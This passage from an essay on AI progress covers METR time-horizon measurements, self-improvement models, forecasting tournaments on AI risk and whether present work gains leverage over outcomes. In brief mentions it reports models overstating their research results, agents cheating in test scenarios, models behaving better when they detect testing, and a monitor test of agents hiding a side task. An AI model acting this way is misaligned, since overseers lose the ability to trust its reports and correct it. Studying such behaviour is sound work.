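Anyone who argues that AI will advance faster than safety research, or that institutions will be too slow to cope with it, needs to know how fast each is moving. That means estimating the current pace of AI capability, the likely pace once AI systems do most AI research, and the pace of safety work. Researchers have measured current capability in several ways, and the results don't agree well. They have models and some early evidence of how fast AI-run research would move, but nobody has an accepted measure of progress in safety.

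### Time horizons

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It rates an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Collect self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
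2. Pay professionals to attempt them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
3. Run the AI six times on each task.
4. Fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time.
5. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the AI's 50% time horizon.

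An AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a two-hour horizon and b equal to 1, the AI would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The even chance of success applies to such tasks overall, not to each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the fair comparison is with a freelancer or a new employee, not with somebody who knows the project.

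By May 2026 METR warned that its tasks were too short to measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new measurements from a harder set of tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold each year.

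The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would change if the error increased with task length, which could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not check whether it did.

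### What a doubling is worth

Even a reliable doubling time doesn't show that AI is improving at a steady pace, because the doublings may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

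Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks this problem affects every measure of AI. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but no scale of AI capability has equal steps. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. If he is right, anyone who claims that AI is "accelerating" needs to say which quantity they mean. It is usually safer to ask when AI will be able to do a specific task that matters to the argument, such as running a cyberattack without help, because this doesn't require a general scale.

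No single benchmark measures "AI progress" as a whole, though people often treat one as if it did. Developers can train models by trial and error on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, so those abilities have improved quickly. The new METR tests also included work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

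Results from ordinary work can also differ greatly from benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

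Naam discusses two objections to his comparison. He had to estimate the benchmark figures from scores on a different index, and people may give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, which would make it look worse. But measurement error alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), reports a milder version of the same result. The best models scored 65% on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects.

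You can often recognise the mistake because the evidence is about software and the conclusion is about the economy or war. METR's trend is relevant to a company that wants to know when AI could write most of its code, but predicting when AI will run a ministry requires evidence about work where nobody can quickly tell whether it went well.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to ordinary paid work. It measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as the human professional had. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, working at high effort, scored 41.3%.

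This is strong evidence that AI can now do a good deal of paid work that was beyond it a year earlier. Anyone who took the 2.5% as a sign that such work was decades away was wrong. However, only one model did this well, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same comparison. An argument about what is technically possible should therefore use a different figure from an argument about the AI most customers have.

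We can't infer from the jump how much more capable AI became, because the score counts projects that pass a fixed standard. If many projects are about equally difficult, a modest improvement can carry a model past the standard on all of them at once. Suppose success follows the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, so that equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. Going from 2.5% to 41.3% multiplies the odds by about 27. An equal gain before that would have raised the score from 0.1% to 2.5%, and another afterwards would raise it from 41.3% to 95%. These three equal gains in capability add about 2, 39 and 54 points. Only five points would then remain, so progress would seem to stop even if it continued at the same pace.

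### Extending the trend

Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, in three years AI will complete tasks that take a person about twenty working years. If it doubles every seven months, which is close to the average from 2019 to 2025, in three years AI will complete tasks that take a person about eight working months. Each rate fits some stretch of the past, so a forecaster can easily choose one without noticing.

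A trend also depends on conditions that may not last. In 2023, Tom Davidson, who researches takeoff speeds, cited an estimate that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing fourfold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about a thousand, and someone would have to pay for it. Developers have also been moving computing power into trial-and-error training, a shift that can't continue once all of it is used that way.

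But extending an old trend can also make a forecast too low. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Less than two months later, one model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, by November models had reached a time horizon of about a working week.

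People did nearly all the research behind the trends up to 2025, and that is the condition most likely to change. If AI takes over that work, AI progress becomes one of the causes of further AI progress, and the old rate becomes a poor guide to the new one.

### When progress feeds on itself

Chalmers's example of diminishing returns showed that AI could keep improving itself without ever speeding up. To show what determines whether it speeds up, Davidson imagined a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After three papers, it has found a way to run on half the computing power, so the same computers can now run two copies.

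Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes four papers. Two copies write those in two months, so progress has sped up even though this doubling took more work. If the next doubling takes eight papers instead, the two copies need four months, and progress has slowed down. Davidson calls the first case "Foom" and the second "Fizzle". Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

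This threshold determines whether the doublings speed up or slow down. If each doubling takes 4/3 times as much work as the last, the doublings take 3 months, 2 months, 1⅓ months and so on. An infinite series of them would finish in nine months, though physical limits would end the pattern long before then. If each doubling takes 8/3 times as much work as the last, they take 3 months, 4 months, 5⅓ months and so on, and AI keeps improving for ever, but more and more slowly.

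By 2023 Epoch AI had tried to estimate the real figure from the history of image-recognition software. Each doubling of efficiency seemed to take slightly less than twice as much effort as the last, which is just low enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson warned that the data were very noisy and that other kinds of AI might be different.

The example also assumes that research needs only researchers, but testing ideas in AI also takes computing power, and large experiments take a lot of it. Davidson considers this the strongest objection to a rapid acceleration. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies their output by √2, or about 1.4. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling takes less than 1.4 times as much work as the last. The accelerating series above would still accelerate, but it would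 take more than four years instead of nine months. On Epoch AI's figure, progress would slow down.

Davidson did not think any of these bottlenecks was decisive, because AI researchers could plan experiments better, stop them sooner and learn more from each result. He also pointed out that even a fizzle might begin with a period when software improves ten times as fast as it does now. Such a burst could be as dangerous as a lasting acceleration for anyone who has to keep the system under control.

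### Has it started?

The most direct evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their central estimate, which was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

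Other people can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had also been running its own controlled trial of how much AI speeds up programmers, but its *Progress Report* (2026) says the method is no longer reliable. Some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to save them so much time, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit.

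Tests of whether AI can do research by itself have been less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

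The experiments cover too few research problems to establish a rate, and they are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic. Suppose AI does 90% of a researcher's work almost instantly but can't do the other 10%, which includes choosing what to work on. The researcher then gets ten times as much done, even though the AI would fail if left alone. Making the AI better at the 90% brings almost no further gain, but each part of the remaining 10% that it learns to do brings a large one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which the company's systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set priorities and judge the results. The company doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run.

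### Ord's doubts and Cotra's arithmetic

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks that AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, he said that much depends on what AI research consists of. If progress comes mainly from trying small changes and keeping the ones that help, present models may be able to do it, and growth could be explosive. But progress may also need rare new ideas. His examples are connectionism (building intelligence from networks of simple units) and the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. He didn't think models had shown they could produce such ideas.

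He makes a similar point about mathematics. AI can prove a statement that somebody has already written down, but nobody could have asked the questions of information theory before Claude Shannon invented it. By this standard, even proving a very famous conjecture wouldn't show that AI can create a new field.

Ord also expects a delay between superintelligence and its effects. He compares a system that became extremely intelligent inside a data centre to a brilliant graduate with no work experience. For some jobs, it might need between six months and twenty years to perform at a senior level. He holds all this tentatively. His median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science is 2038, but he can't rule out that it will arrive within nine months.

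The strongest case on the other side came four months later, when Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated from METR's findings at Anthropic that software research is going two to three times as fast as before. AI progress comes from more computing power and better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three, so software research is going three times as fast. Cotra uses a range to allow for uncertainty.

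Speeding up software research by a given factor takes a larger factor of labour, because researchers share limited computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour, so Cotra's range becomes four to nine times. Keeping up the pace takes still more labour as ideas get harder to find, and she settles on about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra compares the tenfold increase to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. If the acceleration compounds, she argues, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

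Her argument is a good answer to anyone who thought that diminishing returns or scarce computing power had already made rapid acceleration impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. But Cotra's tenfold figure depends heavily on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally. The same assumption means that ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, which is a reason to expect the next doubling to be hard to achieve.

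A doubled pace doesn't refute Ord either, because he allows for a temporary acceleration. A single doubling could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain from handing routine work to machines. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the company's internal models rule that out. To tell an explosion from a one-off gain, we can check whether the pace keeps rising. Davidson's condition for acceleration probably holds if the pace doubles again within a year without a matching increase in computing power, and probably doesn't if the pace stays at twice the old rate.

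### Why nobody has a rate for safety

To judge whether AI safety will keep up with capabilities, we need to know how fast each is advancing. Progress in safety is harder to measure because the systems people worry about most don't exist yet, and success on today's systems may not carry over to them. People therefore tend to rely on figures that are easier to get.

Failure rates are the most useful of these. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which included a comparison of how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences that large should matter to anyone choosing a model, but results from a single date don't show how fast models are improving. A company could have reached 0.8% by improving rapidly, or it could have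 been there for a year. Measuring the rate of improvement would require giving the same scenarios to successive models, and the result would be misleading if developers had trained their models on those scenarios in the meantime. A further problem with any test of behaviour is that, as METR notes, AI systems usually detect when somebody is testing them and behave better when they do.

Headcount and spending are easy to track over time, but they measure effort rather than progress. A field can double its staff without learning much more, and one good idea can save years of work.

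Some safety scores also rise just because models become more capable. For example, a model that knows more will give fewer false answers to factual questions, even if nobody has tried to make it more honest, and it may also be better at deceiving people when it has a reason to. A fairer way to measure what the safety work added would be to compare two equally capable models, only one of which had received the new safety training.

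### Improving every year and still falling behind

Suppose that every year developers halve the rate at which AI agents make serious errors, which would be impressive. Suppose also that people give the agents ten times as many unsupervised tasks each year, and that society can tolerate at most ten serious errors a year.

| Year | Unsupervised tasks | Error rate | Serious errors | Error rate needed | Times too high |
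|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1% | 1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.25% | 250 | 0.01% | 25 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 0.125% | 1,250 | 0.001% | 125 |

If the rate of serious errors per task halved each year while the number of tasks grew tenfold, a company could truthfully announce each year that its agents were safer than ever, even as the number of serious errors rose fivefold. These figures are invented, but errors increase whenever the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. If the number of tasks only doubled each year, the number of errors would stay the same. If errors also became more harmful as agents took on more important work, the error rate would have to fall faster to keep the total harm from rising.

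The choice of scale matters here too. Only the ratio of the actual error rate to the one needed tracks the number of serious errors, which are what people would suffer from. The gap in percentage points is also accurate, but it shrinks from 0.4 in year 1 to 0.24 in year 2 and 0.124 in year 3, which makes the actual rate seem to be catching up with the one needed.

Researchers might be able to measure the relative speed of AI and AI safety directly when a safeguard and a threat face each other in the same test. METR tried something like this in early 2026. It gave AI agents a hidden task to do alongside their official one, and had a second AI monitor them for signs of it. How often the monitor caught them depended on the relative strength of the two models. Researchers could repeat the test with each generation of models, using the best monitor people trusted against the most capable agent.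 A declining detection rate would show that this safeguard was falling behind the agents, provided the agents were actually trying to avoid being caught. The result would apply only to that one safeguard.

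## Asking forecasters with and without a deadline

When two people disagree about AI risk, it is often unclear whether they expect different outcomes or the same outcome at different times. One way to find out is to ask both for a forecast with a deadline, then ask again with a much later one. If most of the disagreement disappears, it was probably about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, did something close to this in 2023.

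### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The year before, the institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records at predicting events. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

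Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments, and others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. To test these suspicions, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In this format, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

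The organisers recruited 22 people. The eleven sceptics had taken part in the tournament, put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of this group. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence of how divided experts are in general.

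Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and each had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
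| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant intellectual fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe here means extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The groups' forecasts of such a catastrophe began about 25 percentage points apart and finished about 20 apart. The arguments had little to do with this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had reacted to AI more seriously than they had expected.

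Such stubbornness is common. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

### A thousand years

The groups were much closer over 1,000 years, with medians of 30% and 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) summarises this by saying that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in that time. That is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the sceptics' 0.12% rises to 30% over the longer period.

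The question changed along with the deadline. The question with the longer deadline counted extinction, a halving of the human population because of misalignment, and a drop in average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. A world of miserable people would count as a severe harm on this question, but not as an existential catastrophe. Some of the convergence may therefore come from the wider list of harms, and we can't tell how much from the two medians. The medians could even be close despite a disagreement, if one group was thinking mostly of extinction and the other of misery.

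The forecasts about mass death provide a partial check, because they cover a broader range of harm but keep the 2100 deadline. The sceptics' median rose from 0.12% to 1%, but the concerned group's median rose more, widening the gap to 31 percentage points. Counting more kinds of mass death therefore does not narrow the gap, although counting very low well-being might.

Other answers suggest that time matters a great deal. The concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. Both groups answered an identically worded question about when AI would displace humans as the main force in the world, and their median dates were 405 years apart. Yet both were about 90% confident that AI would surpass people at nearly all intellectual work by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen after that. This fits Cotra's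 view that people now differ more about takeoff than about the arrival of AGI. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Unlike the sceptics' assumption, this one isn't about speed, and it would be just as worrying if the replacement took five hundred years.

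Nobody knows how accurate forecasts over such long periods are. Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years. A thousand-year forecast is better evidence of what the forecaster believes than of what will happen, as several participants said of their own forecasts.

### Why short-term questions explained so little

Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted to know whether any event before 2030 would settle the argument. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and had participants spend about an hour on each of four questions that were worded more carefully. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would think about the risk by 2100 if the answer was yes.

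Each crux received two scores. The first, the value of information, measures how much the answer is expected to change one person's forecast. For example, suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and a question has a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower the forecast to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two forecasts average 25%, as they must if the participant is consistent. Measured as entropy, the answer would remove about 5% of this person's uncertainty on average. At least half the participants in each group had a question that scored about that well or better.

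The value of discrimination measures how much the answer to a question would narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each side, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

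The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that we should expect a low score, since people who disagree a lot would already disagree less if a single question could settle the matter. But a single question can sometimes settle a large disagreement. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 0.1%, and they agree that it would be 40% if a certain event happened by 2030 and zero otherwise. The first must think the event has a 50% chance, and the second a 0.25% chance. They disagree only about whether the event will happen, so in 2030 they will agree about the risk.

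If they agree that the event has a 20% chance, the first would go to 30% after a "yes" and 17.5% after a "no", and the second to 0.3% and 0.05%. The gap would grow to 29.7 points or shrink to about 17.5, so its expected size is 19.9 points, the same as today. When two people agree about how likely an event is, learning the outcome can't be expected to bring them closer. The low scores therefore suggest that the groups disagreed less about what would happen by 2030 than about what it would mean for the rest of the century.

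One limit of the search is that the scores weight each answer by its probability, so an alarming but very unlikely event scores poorly even if it would persuade every sceptic. The questions that scored best for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Rapid economic growth, which people often bring up in this debate, would not have changed either group's views much.

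### Too slow about AI, too fast about hydrogen

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions were known. In September the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the chances they had assigned to four results that came about:

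| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the experts in 2030. On that question alone, the outcome favours the experts' view of AI progress by nearly four to one. Multiplying the four ratios together would be a mistake, because language models improving faster than expected probably explains all of them.

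A sceptic who gave a low risk because impressive AI seemed far away should now expect the dangerous capabilities sooner and raise their forecast for the coming decades. But most of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected AI to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work this century. Their forecasts were low because they expected a delay of centuries between that and AI displacing humans. A mathematics benchmark is very weak evidence about the length of that delay.

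The tournament's other results give some support to the idea that the physical world changes slowly. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends.

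The results also did not show whose view of the long-term danger was better, because the correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk was close to zero. Forecasters can also overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI reports that for 2025 they expected scores of around 90% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, about ten points higher than models achieved.

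### How fast researchers want AI to go

People can agree about the danger of AI and still want it to progress at different speeds. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in pace affected all projects equally. That assumption removes the worry that a careful developer would lose to a careless one.

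Five percent of the researchers chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Nearly as many preferred slowing down (35%) as speeding up (39%).

The survey also included questions about computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want. More than half the respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers are consistent if one expects the problem to become serious later, or to be easier to study once more advanced systems exist. The survey had no question about which reason people had.

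Opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the rise from 35% can't be read as a trend. Researchers who want to slow down may also still want AGI eventually. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI professionals, most of the safety researchers wanted people to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", though the survey included only about ten safety researchers.

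### Putting the question at two horizons

To find out whether a panel disagrees about timing, the organiser can proceed like this:

1. Describe one outcome precisely, and use the same words at every horizon. To study a wider set of harms as well, ask about it separately at each horizon.
2. Ask for the probability of that outcome by 2100 and within 1,000 years. The second number can't be lower than the first.
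3. Ask half the panel for probabilities by given years, and the other half for the years by which they would give certain probabilities. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first wording put the 50% point 34 years away and the second only 17.
4. Ask how long the dangerous stage would last once it began. Someone who expects a sudden takeover in 2400 and someone who expects a gradual one starting next year might give similar dates for the end of human control.

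Conditional questions help with the last step because people who disagree about when AI will reach a given level can still compare their answers. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 18 forecasters for the probability that AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027.

If the forecasts are far apart for 2100 but close over 1,000 years, the panel probably disagrees about timing. If they stay far apart, some members think the danger will pass or was never real. Convergence means little when everybody's answer approaches 100%, because the horizon is too long to show their differences.

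You can also use this exercise to compare your view with someone else's. Suppose that in 2026 you put the chance of people permanently losing control of AI at 2% by 2100 and 30% within 1,000 years, and a friend says 20% and 40%. Your forecasts imply average hazard rates of about 0.03% a year until 2100 and 0.04% a year afterwards, while your friend's imply about 0.3% and 0.03%. You nearly agree about later centuries, so you should discuss why your friend thinks the rest of this century is ten times as dangerous as you do.

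## Deciding whether an eventual outcome is a reason to act now

People can agree that AI will transform the world, and even agree about when, and still disagree about whether anyone should work on it today. The usual argument for doing so is short:

1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects.
2. It will arrive sooner or later.
3. Therefore people should work on it now.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years, which is at least as important as anything AI might do and much more certain, but nobody thinks we should start moving the planet this year. To reach the conclusion, we also have to assume that work done now can change the outcome, that the change will last, and that later work could not achieve the same thing more easily. Moving the planet does not meet the last condition, because people have hundreds of millions of years to find a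 better method.

How long a change must last to matter depends on whom it is meant to help. Preventing a disaster in 2035 would matter enormously to the people alive then, even if the effects had disappeared by 2200. But many writers on AI risk appeal to the interests of everyone who might live over the next million years, so their arguments depend on effects that last about that long.

An argument with this gap usually includes evidence only for its first two lines. It covers at length how powerful AI will be, but not what any particular person, company or government could do about it.

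### An Englishman in 1780

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), Garfinkel (2018) described the gap between expecting an outcome eventually and having a reason to act now. He considered the argument that the long-run future matters most, that technology will probably make it very different from the present, and that AI is likely to change it more than most technologies. He found these claims persuasive but said they were not enough to justify working on AI.

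Garfinkel asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wants to help industrialisation go well and to make a foreseeable difference that lasts to the present day. Industrialisation was about to transform the world, but it isn't clear that this man could have done much about it. Garfinkel thought the same was true of individuals in the early days of electricity, steel and the wheel.

The Englishman lacks leverage, which is how much a given amount of effort can permanently change the outcome. According to Garfinkel, leverage over the long run requires something that could go either way, that will last once it is settled, and whose consequences people can foresee to be good or bad. An outcome probably has to be important for anyone to have this kind of leverage over it, but there are many important outcomes over which nobody has it.

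The example is more convincing about steam engines than about the other things the man might have done. He could have joined the campaign against the slave trade, which was beginning in Britain in the 1780s. Some historians believe that abolition was not bound to happen. If they are right, he would have had a chance to influence one of the great questions of the industrial age without working on machines.

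Garfinkel considered three ways in which AI might offer leverage:

- **War.** AI could make conflict between great powers more likely, for instance by favouring attack over defence. He thought this plausible but hardly researched, and doubted that even a mid-sized war would have much effect on the very long run.
- **Lock-in.** Decisions about AI might become permanent. He replied that very few decisions have lasted even for centuries, and that it is hard to know what to make permanent when everything around it will change. He didn't expect irreversible decisions about AI soon, even if progress was rapid.
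- **Accidents.** In the standard story, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other, receives a simple goal such as making paperclips, and pursues it disastrously. Garfinkel objected that developers work the other way round, giving a system feedback while it is still weak. Machines had also learned things nobody can state precisely, such as how to recognise a face, so he saw no clear reason why they could not learn human preferences.

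He still recommended working on AI. He thought people could not be very confident of having a lasting effect through any cause, but AI work at least had plausible ways to achieve one. It was also neglected, as probably fewer than a hundred people worked on AI safety and governance with the very long run in mind.

### What eight years of progress changed

AI's progress since 2018 has mostly confirmed what Garfinkel already accepted, that AI will be important. Models that can finish a week's work make this clearer and suggest that the largest effects will come sooner, but they don't show that anybody can steer those effects.

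Some of his supporting points are weaker now. AI is already speeding up research at one leading developer, so irreversible decisions about AI could be only a few years away. Users also routinely type a one-sentence goal into a system that is already very capable, which is close to the order of events he found unrealistic. But these systems usually understand the sentence, which supports his doubt that human preferences would be too subtle for a machine to learn. People now worry more about whether AI systems will act on their intentions than about whether the systems understand them.

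He also complained that hardly any sceptics had answered the case for AI risk point by point. Several have since done so at length. Neglect is now a weaker reason to recommend the work, because far more than a hundred people do it.

None of this helps the Englishman. To answer Garfinkel's central objection, we would need cases in which a few people made a lasting change to how AI developed and could foresee that it would be good. Google's decision to publish the transformer may have brought advanced AI much closer, so individual choices can probably affect when it arrives. It is much less clear whether that choice made the outcome better.

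Garfinkel suggested watching for "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. The reasons have changed since the paperclip story. People may simply have learned more, but in that case some of them should have become less confident, at least for a while, when an old reason failed.

### The golf ball and the hole

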